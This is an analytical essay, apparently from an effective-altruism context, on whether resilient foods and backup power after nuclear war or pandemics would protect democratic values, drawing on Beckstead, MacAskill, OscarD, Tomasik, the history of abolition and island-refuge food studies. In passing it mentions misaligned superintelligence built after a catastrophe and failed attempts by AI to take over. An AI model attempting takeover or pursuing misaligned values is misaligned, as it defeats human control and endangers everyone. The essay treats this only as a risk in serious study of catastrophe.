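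Trade is still not guaranteed. If each government expects the other to ban exports, both may ban them, and both populations will starve. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which cooperation is the best choice for each side only if it trusts the other to cooperate. Resilient foods make a good outcome possible, but governments have to know about them and trust each other enough to use them. They would also have to decide before stored food ran out. A published plan or a successful pre-war trial might therefore affect the politics before the new foods had fed many people.

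For the remaining scenario, a pandemic, Denkenberger wants countries to be ready to very quickly scale up air filters, workers' housing and his other protections, along with glycol vapour, which can disinfect air. He thinks this would make the outcome far better. If electricity and industry stopped anyway, he expects backup supplies of basic needs would also lead to better values.

He says less about how this would happen in a pandemic than in a nuclear war. A pandemic would leave power stations intact, so workers could restart them once it was safe, and good preparation might prevent most of the scarcity. But people afraid of infection would have a reason to avoid strangers and close borders even if everyone had enough to eat. Stored food would not ease that fear, though air filters might.

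Denkenberger adds a reason that applies to all three cases. Resilience makes the collapse of civilisation less likely, so people are less likely to have to rebuild their institutions from a much lower starting point. He admits to "a lot of uncertainty" about whether values would be better or worse the second time, but he favours keeping the present ones because he thinks they are fairly good compared with what we could have had.

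### How a catastrophe could do lasting harm

Beckstead had already argued that catastrophes short of extinction could damage values. His strategy, which he called a "dual focus", was to prevent or prepare for events that would kill hundreds of millions of people as well as events that would kill everyone.

He defended the dual focus partly by pointing out how unusual recent centuries have been. Democracy and religious tolerance spread, reformers abolished slavery, women gained more equal rights, and violence fell. He knew of no other period with comparable progress, and he doubted that anyone could confidently explain it. If he were sure that a catastrophe would only delay history and not change its course, he would agree that only something like extinction would change the long-term future. Because he wasn't sure, he compared humanity to a person who knows nothing about saplings and has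 to guess whether one that has lost 40% of its branches will still become a great redwood.

He described several ways the harm could last. Some lead to delayed extinction, and others change the values of a civilisation that survives.

| Effect of the catastrophe | How the harm could last | Side under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Science stalls | Another disaster kills everyone before progress resumes | Extinction |
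| Science stalls | An authoritarian regime takes hold in the meantime, and technology later makes it permanent | Values |
| Culture turns against openness and tolerance | The new culture spreads across the world and never loses its hold | Values |
| Authoritarian states gain power over open societies | One becomes as influential as the United States and holds back progress | Both |
| War between states becomes common again | A later war with more powerful weapons kills everyone | Extinction |
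| Less capable and thoughtful people control new technology | They build a superintelligent AI with misaligned values | Values |

Only part of this supports Denkenberger. The possibility that a catastrophe leads to extinction a century later is a good reason to worry about catastrophes that don't kill everyone at first, but the loss still counts on the extinction side. Beckstead also considered permanent stagnation, in which people keep much of their technology but never develop space travel, but that doesn't fit neatly on either side.

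His account of stalled science depends on who dies as well as how many. He supposed that progress needs experienced scientists, students who can learn from them in person, inventors who can apply the results, and institutions that support all this. Innovative science is concentrated in fairly few places, so a catastrophe that hit those places hardest could slow progress for decades or return it to the much slower rates of the preindustrial world.

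Colin Rust, a commenter on the post, gave the First World War as a smaller example. It killed many scientists, including Henry Moseley, often called the greatest experimental physicist of his time. Rust also thought crises tend to cluster, because the war arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. If he is right, limiting the damage from one catastrophe might also prevent the next.

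Beckstead's point about technological mistakes is the closest to Denkenberger's claim about AI. He thought the conditions for making irreversible decisions were favourable by historical standards. He expected a greater risk of misaligned superintelligence if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it under an authoritarian regime in a violent world. The same would apply to decisions about geoengineering and human genetic enhancement.

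He presented much of this as speculation. He also considered ways a catastrophe might help, such as serving as a warning, and judged that they did not outweigh the harm. He acknowledged that this judgement would be hard to justify formally.

### Lost democracies and lost trust

MacAskill reached a similar view in a short section on sub-extinction catastrophes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He gives two reasons to think they could do lasting harm.

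A catastrophe could destroy existing democracies. MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic than we should expect if history ran again from an earlier point. If today's democracies are partly a matter of luck, a world that lost them might not get as many back. When a reader, OscarD, asked why a nuclear war would make the world less democratic, MacAskill answered that North America and Europe would suffer disproportionate damage. Whether they would depends on which countries fought and where the bombs fell.

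His other reason is that he expects a catastrophe to change culture, making people less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas. A country could keep its elections and still change in all these ways, so the harm could reach countries far from the fighting.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill also expects new sources of catastrophe as technology advances, including artificial viruses, huge numbers of armed drones and failed attempts by AI to take over. For many risks, such as pandemics, he thinks a catastrophe that falls short of extinction is far more likely than extinction. He concludes that longtermists shouldn't assume that preventing extinction deserves priority. But he presents the two reasons as his own expectations and warns that he hasn't vetted the essay's proposals deeply.

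MacAskill's wider argument in *Better Futures* explains why a small change in values could matter a lot. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could feasibly be. Raising that 10% to 11% would add eight times as much value as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81%.

This helps the case for resilience less than it seems to. MacAskill expects the future to fall far short of its potential even without a catastrophe, and spare food and generators won't fix that. At most, resilience could stop a catastrophe from lowering F further, say from 10% to 8%. The relevant comparison is therefore between the avoided extinctions and that avoided loss, not the full gap between 10% and 100%.

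Another of MacAskill's arguments, which he credits to the economist Phil Trammell, bears more directly on resilience. If someone's efforts make the difference between extinction and survival, the world was probably already badly coordinated or vulnerable, so its future is likely to be worse than average. Resilience is an especially clear case, because it prevents extinction only after a catastrophe has done enormous damage. If civilisations saved this way have futures worth half as much as an undamaged civilisation's, the benefit of resilience from preventing extinction is half what the reduction in risk would suggest.

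A commenter called Larks disagreed that such worlds would be worse. Competition between countries and companies creates much of the danger, but Larks argued that it has also been one of the most positive forces in human development. A dangerous world might therefore have a good future if it survived. MacAskill accepted the historical claim, with caveats, but thought it "at best very murky" whether we could infer much about the future from past success. One of his reasons was that free societies have prospered largely by producing scientific and economic growth, and he doubted that this would set them apart after AGI.

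### The 2025 forum debate

EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) addressed the broader choice between preventing extinction and improving the future. It ran from 17 to 23 March on the forum, a website for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. In *Discussion Thread*, the organiser, Tremlett (2025), asked users how far they agreed that one more person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by improving futures in which we survive.

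Several people who favoured work on extinction doubted that anyone could reliably improve the distant future. A user called Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett shared the doubt about tractability and was also uneasy about shaping the future in detail, because ideals he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. On the other side, Derek Shiller pointed out that almost everyone has a reason to prevent extinction, whereas few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future.

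Peter Wildeford and Owen Cotton-Barratt both questioned the choice between preventing extinction and improving the long-term future. Wildeford noted that extinction is very hard to bring about, and that much practical policy work deals with many kinds of catastrophe at once. Cotton-Barratt thought a lot of work affects both the chance of extinction and the value of survival. Resilience can do both, since the same food factory might save the last survivors in one catastrophe and prevent a war over grain in another.

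The wording also led people to answer somewhat different questions, none of them specifically about resilience. "Our extinction" meant the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, so a world in which AI had replaced humans might count as survival. William Kiely ignored this definition when he voted, and Tremlett considered changing it during the week.

### From preventing catastrophes to resilience

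For resilience, the doubt about tractability is mainly a doubt about premise 3. Beckstead's mechanisms and MacAskill's two reasons are mostly evidence for premise 2, that catastrophes damage values. Beckstead doesn't separate preventing catastrophes from preparing for them, and MacAskill's section is about prevention. Someone could accept everything they say and still doubt that feeding people after a war would improve those people's politics.

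Preventing a war prevents all of its effects on values. Resilience can prevent only the effects that come from shortages and the breakdown of services. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe, *A* the long-term value lost because of the attack itself, and *B* the value lost because of the scarcity that follows. The expected loss is

*p* × (*A* + *B*)

Prevention lowers *p*. Resilience mainly lowers *B*.

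Suppose that *p* is 10% and that the catastrophe would destroy 5% of the future's value. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would save 0.25% of the future's value. Halving the effects of scarcity would save 0.20% if scarcity causes four-fifths of the damage, but only 0.05% if it causes one-fifth. Resilience could still be the better investment if it were cheap enough, and Denkenberger's claim doesn't require resilience to beat prevention. But his claim fails if *B* is close to zero, because resilience would then do almost nothing to protect values.

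Each of MacAskill's reasons could belong partly to *A* and partly to *B*. Bombs could destroy a democracy's capital and kill its leaders, and emergency food such as seaweed could not reverse that. But if most of its people survived the attack and then faced starvation, food might save the country and perhaps its institutions. Similarly, people might lose trust in foreigners and become hostile to them because of the attack, or because foreigners stopped selling them grain. Better food supplies would do much more to reduce the second kind of hostility than the first.

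The effect of resilience also depends on who controls the supplies. Food and electricity can keep an authoritarian government in power as easily as a democratic one. If authoritarian states prepared well and democracies did not, resilience might even shift the balance of power the wrong way, toward the authoritarian states.

Emergency rule is another danger. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but makes all future civilisation 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future falls from 99% to 95% of what it would be with no such risk and no such government, even though extinction is less likely. A government that took sweeping powers to run a rationing system and never gave them up could make the same trade. Wood-gas generators and local water supplies might be safer in this respect than a few large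 food factories, because they would be harder for one authority to control.

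## The case that a rebuilt civilisation's values could be as good or better

Denkenberger's case depends on the claim that a catastrophe would leave the survivors with worse values than they would otherwise have had. Some people doubt that anyone can tell whether this is true. In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Aldred (2022) asked readers of an online forum to imagine 100 worlds much like ours, in all of which civilisation collapses and eventually regains its technology. Aldred then asked how many of these worlds would end up with worse values than before the collapse, how many with similar values, and how many with better ones.

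Aldred counted a world as collapsed if 90% of its people had died. He assumed that technology would return because he thought this almost certain. He let readers decide which values mattered, but gave democracy, individualism, equality and secularism as examples of good ones. He was interested in the net effect over the very long run, so a world that spent thousands of years with worse values and then returned to its old path would count as "similar". This long horizon favours optimistic answers because it gives values time to recover. Denkenberger objects that bad values might be locked in before they can recover.

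| Respondent | Worse | Similar | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldred | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Jack_S | 45 | No figure | 55 |
| Charles Guthmann | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Guthmann, leaving out "similar" | 50 | No figure | 50 |
| Sharmake | 69 | 30 | 1 |

These are guesses by four people in a comment thread. Guthmann wrote that he had "almost no idea" and pointed out that the answers depend on how much change still counts as similar. Zach Stein-Perlman found Aldred's answer too pessimistic but thought the result would depend on what caused the collapse. He also expected differences in survivors' coordination to matter more than differences in their values. David Manheim suspected that most modern values would survive if fewer than 99% of people died, and would go on improving after a delay. He still worried that norms could collapse and might never recover.

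The average effect also depends on how much better or worse each world becomes. On Aldred's figures, if each worse world loses 10% of its long-run value and each better world gains 10%, value falls by 2% on average. If the better worlds gain 20% instead, value rises by 1% on average. Someone could therefore accept that values would get worse more often than better and still expect a small improvement on average.

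### Running history again

Most of the disagreement comes from a thought experiment about re-rolling history, or running it again from an earlier point to see which values emerge. Jack_S heard arguments on both sides in a reading group on Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

The pessimistic argument is that we have been lucky to end up with our present values. Most past societies had much worse values, and a fascist or communist dictatorship might have ruled the whole world for centuries. Present values might therefore be among the best 10% that history could have produced. If a collapse wiped out education and literacy, values would have to develop again, and they would probably turn out worse.

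The optimistic argument assumes that our values are about average among those that history since 1000 BC could have produced. In that case, a rebuilt civilisation's values would on average be as good as ours. Survivors would also start with better moral ideas than people had in 1000 BC, so their civilisation's values might well end up better than ours.

Suppose we could score values from 0 to 100. Let *k* be the score of present values, *m* the average score of a new draw, and *w* the share of present values that survivors pass on. The expected change is then

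(1 − *w*) × (*m* − *k*)

If *m* is 50 and *k* is 90, a fresh draw loses 40 points on average. If survivors pass on three-quarters of their values, they lose only 10. If *k* is also 50, they should expect no change however much they pass on, and if *k* is below 50, they should expect to gain. The second half of the optimistic argument is, in effect, that *m* is higher for people who start from where we are.

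Survivors of a real collapse would start with the values they already held. In the collapse Aldred describes, about 800 million people would survive, and the adults among them would remember elections, courts and schools. They would teach their children some of what they believed. Many of the libraries Rodriguez counted would also survive, so a complete loss of literacy seems unlikely.

How much survivors passed on would depend heavily on how long rebuilding took, and Rodriguez's range is 100 to 3,700 years. After 100 years, some people would have known grandparents who voted, but after 3,700 our democracies would be as remote as the Bronze Age is to us. Survivors would also pass on harmful attitudes, such as hatred of whoever had attacked them.

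### Whether present values are unusually good

Manheim thought it "very weird" to assume that we had been lucky. Moral reasoning has developed once, so he saw no reason why it wouldn't develop again. Jack_S replied that small changes might have made it develop quite differently. For example, classical Athens might have produced a philosophy more like Confucianism, or periods of moral stagnation might have lasted much longer. An empire with different moral foundations from the British or American ones might have dominated the modernising world.

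Manheim agreed that the results would vary, but did not agree that ours was better than most. Other empires might have led people to a more egalitarian view of economics, or to start trying to improve the world much earlier. Jack_S granted that it is hard to judge how lucky we have been over several thousand years. He thought the last few centuries were easier, because he could name several empires, including the Nazi and Soviet ones, whose dominance would probably have spread worse moral ideas.

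The record of past societies can't settle whether a rebuilt civilisation's values would be as good as ours. Ancient Rome is an earlier stage of the only history we have, not an alternative version of the twenty-first century. Its cruelty shows that values have improved since, but we would see that improvement whether it was a fluke or almost bound to happen.

People also judge their own values by those same values. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, notes that Romans probably congratulated themselves on their moral progress too. OscarD still thinks the arguments for real moral progress are strong enough to overcome this doubt.

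If many cultures have moved towards the same values independently, a rebuilt civilisation might do so too. *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan 2021) discusses a dispute about why cultures have converged on liberal moral values. Michael Huemer treats the convergence as evidence of objective moral progress, whereas Nathan Cofnas explains it largely by self-interest. Either explanation would give some hope for a rebuilt civilisation, since moral truths would still be there to discover and people would still have interests. But modern cultures have traded with, conquered and copied one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of isolated cultures would be.

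William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are also cautious about what today's agreement shows in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* They argue that people easily agree on health, wealth and autonomy because these help with almost any goal. A rebuilt civilisation would probably value them for the same reason, but its people might still disagree with us about how to use wealth or who should get it.

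### Whether democracy would come back

OscarD's post is the most detailed reply to Beckstead and MacAskill. OscarD considers a nuclear war that starts during a race to build superintelligent AI and reduces the world's population to below a billion. He expects the recovered civilisation to be democratic, though probably less so than the world is now. He also disputes the claim that the war would hit democracies hardest, a claim that depends on where the bombs and nuclear winter would do the most damage.

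The argument about contingency rests on a rough count of how often democracy arose independently. OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how closely it was connected to earlier democracies, then quickly checked the borderline cases. Democracy seemed to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. OscarD calls this "weak evidence" and concludes that if more than a few dozen independent societies survived, at least one would probably develop some democratic features.

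The arithmetic is consistent with that. If each of 36 isolated societies had a 4 in 74 chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − (70/74)³⁶, or about 86%. But the 4 in 74 rate is doubtful. It would be higher if it excluded the many civilisations that could have learned about democracy from others and so had no chance to invent it independently. Also, one partly democratic society among 36 would be far from a democratic world.

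As OscarD says, it matters more which society industrialises first and spreads across the world. The argument comes from *Why Nations Fail*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They distinguish inclusive institutions, which give many people a share in government, from extractive ones, which let a small group exploit everyone else. If inclusive institutions produce more long-run growth, more democratic societies are likely to come to dominate a rebuilt world.

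But the theory allows that extractive institutions can also deliver growth while an economy is far from the technological frontier, according to a summary of the book that Brian Tomasik quotes in Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). Survivors of a collapse with old textbooks and machines to copy would be in that position for a long time. A dictatorship could rebuild known technology well and fall behind only when people needed to invent something new, by which time it might already control most of the world. Tomasik also expects technology to return more reliably than democracy, because rival states force one another to develop weapons and industry, and he points to China as a technologically advanced country that is not a democracy.

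OscarD's other argument is about who would survive the first years. Ruthless people might do well at first by looting, but communities that cooperated unusually well might outlast them over several years. OscarD leans towards thinking that cooperators would do better overall. This is plausible for growing food, which takes months of work that a raid can quickly undo.

Cooperation within a group doesn't guarantee kindness to outsiders. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that a civilisation would have to be fairly peaceful to recover and settle space, since endless fighting would prevent both. Tomasik replied that authoritarian rule or strong group loyalty could also stop people from fighting among themselves. The communities that survived best might be very cooperative and still have less compassion for strangers than people have now.

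Overall, OscarD thinks post-collapse values would be about as good as today's. Present values may be unusually good, and if so OscarD would expect them to fall partway back towards the average, but would also expect survivors to remember a good deal, including that slavery was wrong.

### The abolition of slavery

Historians have studied this question most closely in the case of slavery. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire from 1833. If economic growth had made abolition inevitable, a civilisation that rebuilt its industry would presumably abolish slavery too, even if it had forgotten our reasons for doing so.

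Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, traces the debate over why Britain gave up slavery to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Williams argued that Britain did so because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. In the 1970s, researchers showed that the Atlantic slave economy had remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century. The historian Seymour Drescher used the word "econocide" for Britain's decision to end such a profitable trade, according to an article in The New York Review of Books.

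The historian Christopher Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the origins of British abolitionism were "deeply contingent". As Wyman-McCarthy explains, the American Revolution filled politics with talk of slavery and freedom, and losing the colonies made the British question how they ran their empire. Abolition then became useful to people with other aims, such as evangelicals who hoped to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted to strengthen their denomination's identity. MacAskill uses Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future*, but he puts more weight on the choices of individual activists, who happened to be working at a time when values were easy to change.

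In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown went further and called the changes of the nineteenth century "very unlikely" as seen from the eighteenth. Enslaved people had always resisted, but he knew of no earlier movement among people who were not enslaved to abolish slavery everywhere. He also could not think of any slaveholders in the Americas who had given up slavery because it was no longer profitable. He completely rejected the idea that wealth and education bring better values, because the richest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery.

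The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked Brown for the least bad argument that slavery would have ended anyway. Brown said forced labour might have become inefficient in an industrial economy, but that owners also used slaves as soldiers, officials and household servants, and exploited them sexually. Factories would not have ended those uses. He allowed that historians still need to work out how abolition was connected to the Industrial Revolution, which happened in the same country at around the same time, and that nobody can prove what would have happened without the abolitionists.

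He found the rise of industry less surprising in retrospect than the end of slavery. If he is right, a rebuilt civilisation could plausibly industrialise again without the moral change that came with industry the first time.

Without the campaign against slavery, several other reforms might also have come much later or not at all. Brown thinks that the campaigns for women's rights, civil rights and gay rights each made the next more likely, rather than being separate signs of a general trend towards equality, and that the women's movement of the nineteenth century came directly out of the campaign against slavery.

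*What We Owe the Past*, a critique of MacAskill's book in the journal *Logos*, cites his account of British abolition as an example of a "strangely naive" understanding of history. But Wyman-McCarthy finds that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable, so this conclusion doesn't depend on MacAskill's account.

The case of abolition still doesn't show that present values are unusually good. If moral progress depends on chance, we probably missed some improvements and gained others. MacAskill gives the example of factory farming, which he says most people sense is wrong but ignore. In another history, a campaign against it might have succeeded two hundred years ago. Abolition shows that *k* could have been lower, but to know whether *k* is above *m*, we would also need to know how many equally important reforms never happened.

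Survivors of a collapse would also know that slavery had once been illegal everywhere. People in 1750 had no such example, and Brown says that the end of slavery was largely unimaginable before it happened. This knowledge might make slavery much easier to abolish again. It would not be enough on its own, since most eighteenth-century Britons sensed that slavery was wrong and did nothing about it until the politics changed.

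### Warnings, modern ills and extra time

Some people think a catastrophe could improve the future for reasons that have little to do with a new draw of values. In a GiveWell post, Beckstead lists three such arguments he had heard in conversation and rejects each.

A catastrophe might prompt people to prepare for something worse, but Beckstead thought they would mostly prepare for another catastrophe of the same kind. People often cite the 1918 influenza when arguing for better protection against pandemics, but it did little to make anyone careful about nuclear weapons. In the comments, Soeren Mindermann suggested that a disaster caused by poor coordination might teach people to coordinate better in general. Beckstead doubted it, because devastating wars had not made countries noticeably better at cooperating on climate change.

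COVID-19 is a recent test of the idea, and MacAskill finds the effect "real but also limited". He thinks the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic. In some ways it may be worse prepared, since pandemics have become a more partisan subject and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of humanity than the catastrophes discussed here would, so people might learn more from a worse one. But if people didn't prepare much better even for another pandemic, we have little reason to expect them to become wiser about other dangers.

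The second argument is that modern civilisation does more harm than good, for example through its treatment of animals, its inequality or its damage to the environment, so losing it might be an improvement. Beckstead thought modern civilisation's progress was clearly good overall, and that people could correct many of its faults with far less harm than a catastrophe would cause. That is a reason not to want a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that values would be worse after one. A person who believes that factory farming outweighs everything good about modern life could still expect a rebuilt civilisation to be better.

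The third is that a catastrophe might set back technology more than science and social progress, giving people more time to mature before they face advanced AI or powerful genetic enhancement. Beckstead replied that much of the preparation is hard to do decades in advance, because nobody yet knows what will be needed. He thought the character of the people and institutions in charge would matter more, and expected a catastrophe to damage both. Mindermann objected that people and institutions might also improve with more time. Beckstead accepted that, but saw no reason to think a catastrophe would slow technology more than social progress, since it could damage whatever had been driving both.

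The Black Death is the best historical example of a catastrophe with some good effects. Colin Rust pointed out that it left land plentiful and labour scarce in western Europe, so surviving peasants could demand higher wages and move more freely. It also weakened serfdom. Beckstead didn't dispute this, but thought the plague came too early to tell us much about modern societies. Survivors of a nuclear winter might also not benefit in the same way, because the plague left fields intact, whereas a loss of sunlight would destroy harvests first and make food scarcer for each survivor.

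### Catastrophe and political compromise

Tomasik considered many of the same points two years before Beckstead. He mainly wants to reduce suffering and fears that a civilisation that settled space might spread it on an enormous scale, so he doesn't assume that human survival is good. He asks whether a catastrophe would make groups with different values more or less likely to compromise, because compromise would give each group more of what it wants than a fight for control.

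Tomasik's answer depends largely on war. Countries started their nuclear weapons programmes during wars or serious conflicts, from the Manhattan Project to the programmes of India, Pakistan and Israel. War makes governments spend heavily on new technology, accept more risk to get it first, and distrust their rivals. Tomasik expects most large catastrophes to make war more likely, and therefore also a reckless race to build AGI. The winner of such a race might impose its own values and exclude everyone else's.

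He also describes a catastrophe as a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society develops. Things could certainly be better than they are, he writes, but they could also be a lot worse, and he cites the long decline in violence as a reason not to take the risk. He doesn't think everything depends on chance, though, and doubts that slavery would have lasted for ever even if the South had won the American Civil War.

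Tomasik also looked for ways a catastrophe could be beneficial. Hardship might make people care more about suffering, as it has for some people he knows. A shared danger might lead enemies to cooperate. In the 1954 Robbers Cave experiment, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate once they had problems that neither group could solve alone. If large oil reserves encourage authoritarian government, which political scientists dispute, a rebuilt world with less oil might be more democratic. He weighed these possible benefits against the tendency of wars to cause further wars. The Second World War led to the United Nations, but it would not have happened without the First World War.

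He tentatively concluded that catastrophes would probably reduce the chances of compromise on balance. He added that even if they helped, nobody should support them, because so many people care deeply about preventing the immediate harm. This also answers a worry from Jack_S's reading group that a longtermist who was about 70% confident of better values after a collapse might have to call the collapse acceptable or even desirable.

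Tomasik explains why the argument doesn't support measures to help humanity recover. Preventing a catastrophe avoids the disorder that damages compromise. A shelter or space colony does nothing to reduce that disorder, but it helps people survive to settle space, an outcome he fears. It might also lead leaders to take bigger risks because they feel safer. He allows an exception for rare cases in which such measures substantially help to keep society stable after a catastrophe that doesn't cause extinction.

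That exception may cover much of what Denkenberger proposes. Tomasik's examples were shelters and space colonies, which mainly help a few people outlast everyone else. Resilient foods and backup power are meant to keep whole countries working, so they could reduce the disorder itself. Whether they would depends on politics under scarcity, which Tomasik didn't examine.

In July 2015 he added a note saying that he no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from AGI. He had come to think that some catastrophes, such as attacks with engineered pathogens, were more likely than he had assumed to cause extinction rather than just conflict. In estimates he cites from the 2008 Oxford conference, the median chance of extinction was a tenth of the chance of a billion deaths for nuclear war, but a fifth for the worst engineered pandemic. Preventing the pandemic is therefore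 harder to justify than preventing nuclear war for someone who isn't sure that survival is good. People who want humanity to survive have no reason to follow him in this, but they can still accept his argument about war and compromise.

### Avoiding the draw or shaping it

When resilience prevents a collapse, it also prevents the new draw. If *d* is the reduction in the chance of collapse, the expected effect on values is

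*d* × (1 − *w*) × (*k* − *m*)

Suppose that resilience lowers the chance of collapse by 5 percentage points, and that survivors would pass on three-quarters of their values, with the rest replaced at random. If present values score 90 out of 100 and random values average 50, resilience raises the expected score of future values by half a point. If present values score only 50, then however many lives resilience saves, it doesn't raise the expected score.

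Someone can be unsure whether a rebuilt civilisation's values would be better or worse than ours and still expect them to be worse on average. Suppose our present values are equally likely to score 90 or 50, and a rebuilt civilisation's values would score 50 on average. The expected loss from rebuilding is then 20 points. The expected effect is zero only if the chance that our values are unusually good is balanced by an equal chance that they are unusually bad. Guthmann's even split is close to this case. Aldred and Sharmake would see some value in avoiding the need to rebuild, provided that the possible gains weren't much larger than the possible losses.

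The uncertainty also matters less for catastrophes that don't cause collapse. A country that loses a tenth of its people and half its industry keeps its laws, schools and politicians, so it doesn't restart from an earlier point in history. OscarD's arguments about isolated communities and centuries of competition between them hardly apply to it. The important question is whether shortages make its existing politics worse, as in Denkenberger's totalitarianism example.

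Even if a collapse happens, preparation might affect what comes after it. OscarD suggests including moral writing, some of it from effective altruists, in libraries designed to survive a catastrophe. This would raise *w*, the share of present values that people pass on, which helps only if those values are better than the ones a rebuilt civilisation would develop on average. A wider collection might be useful even if they aren't. A history of how abolitionists won, a manual for running elections and a record of unresolved arguments could help later readers improve on us as well as copy us.

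Books would not determine what those readers did. Brown points out that the first antislavery movements cited the Gospels, but that Christian theologians had the same Gospels and had defended slavery for about 1,500 years.

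## Which countries and institutions would survive a catastrophe

Survivors wouldn't need to reinvent democracy if some democracies survived the catastrophe intact. But MacAskill expects a nuclear war to do the most damage in the democracies of North America and Europe. Beckstead feared in his GiveWell post that open societies could lose power relative to authoritarian ones.

OscarD thinks democracies would probably survive better than other countries. Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East would suffer about as badly as the United States and Europe. Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa seem likely to suffer least, and OscarD calls these regions "unusually democratic". OscarD identified them partly by asking AI models, though research on food supplies also gives some support to the claim that democracies would survive better. That research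 gives much less support to the idea that they would be powerful afterwards.

### Bombs, cold and spare food

A country's chances in a nuclear war depend first on whether anyone bombs it. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on how different places would cope with global catastrophes. They think the nine nuclear-armed states are in the most danger. NATO members also face a higher risk, as do countries under an ally's nuclear protection, such as Japan and Australia.

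*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes five of the nine nuclear-armed states as autocracies (Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea) and four as democracies (the United States, Britain, France and Israel). The report is from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which bases its annual ratings on the judgements of thousands of experts. But alliances add mainly democracies to the list of likely targets, so MacAskill is probably right about where the bombs would fall in a war between NATO and Russia. A war between India and Pakistan, however, would hit two autocracies.

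The cold would affect democracies and autocracies more evenly. In a worst-case crop model, 150 million tonnes of soot would cut food production by 97% or more in the United States, Russia, China and France. With 27 million tonnes, France would lose 30%, the United States and China 59%, and Russia 73%.

The Southern Hemisphere would probably cool less, partly because none of its countries has nuclear weapons and the hemisphere where the fires burn tends to lose more sunlight. The surrounding oceans also cool slowly, which keeps temperatures on islands and coasts steadier. Jehn and colleagues cite a study finding that deeper frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25°N.

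Food surpluses matter as much as climate. In the worst case, New Zealand would lose 58% of its food production and the Philippines 60%. New Zealand grows so much for export that it would still have nearly twice what its people need, whereas the Philippines would have less than half.

### The study of island refuges

These food figures come from a 2022 study of nuclear winter by Boyd and Wilson, who wanted to know which island nations could keep a complex society going. They reduced each country's food production per person by the losses in the crop model. They then ruled out any country that fell below 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight.

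Five of the 38 island nations passed in the worst case. (Peer review later changed some of the figures, but not the main conclusions.)

| Country | Kilocalories per person per day now | In the worst case | Extra people it could feed, or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million extra |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million extra |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 extra |
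| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 extra |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 extra |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | 44 million short |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | 61 million short |

Boyd and Wilson then compared the islands on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, political stability and military spending. Australia came first, New Zealand second and Iceland third.

At least four of the five islands that passed are democracies. V-Dem classes Australia and New Zealand as liberal democracies, which have free elections and strong courts, legislatures and civil rights. It classes Vanuatu as an electoral democracy, which has free elections but weaker protections. It counts every country in Western Europe as one or the other. Indonesia and the Philippines are electoral autocracies, although Indonesia is close to the threshold for a democracy.

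The calorie test is better evidence for OscarD than the overall ranking. One of the ranking's 13 factors is a measure of social capital that includes freedom, which gives free countries an advantage. The review by Jehn and colleagues has a similar problem. It also finds Australia the most resilient country, but it treats democracy as a source of resilience when inferring which countries would cope well. Boyd is also one of its authors, and the review acknowledges that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand.

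The food figures are uncertain too. Boyd and Wilson note one estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 30 million tonnes of soot, a fifth of the worst case. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* puts New Zealand's crop losses at 8% to 61% across several nuclear winter scenarios. Cooling of 3°C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury by about 40 days and might stop grain further south from ripening at all.

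Southern South America also looks promising. Jehn and colleagues name Argentina and Brazil among the next best places after Australia in a loss of sunlight, because both are large food producers far from where fighting is likely. They also mention Uruguay and Chile. V-Dem classes Uruguay and Chile as liberal democracies and Argentina and Brazil as electoral democracies, but reports that democracy is weakening in Argentina.

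### Fuel, parts and the risk of losing industry

A country with plenty of food can still lose the ability to harvest and deliver it. In severe nuclear winter conditions, the milk powder that New Zealand now exports could supply about 90% of its people's calories. But farmers and factories would need fuel and spare parts to produce it, and lorries would have to carry it to people instead of ports. New Zealand produces only 76% of the energy it uses, whereas Australia produces more than three times what it uses.

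Boyd and Wilson studied New Zealand in detail and concluded that it could collapse without trade. Stocks of refined fuel would run down, and machines would stop as their parts wore out, because nobody could make replacements locally. If people left the cities, the power and communications systems would lose workers. They think the country could end up with roughly eighteenth-century farming and no industry.

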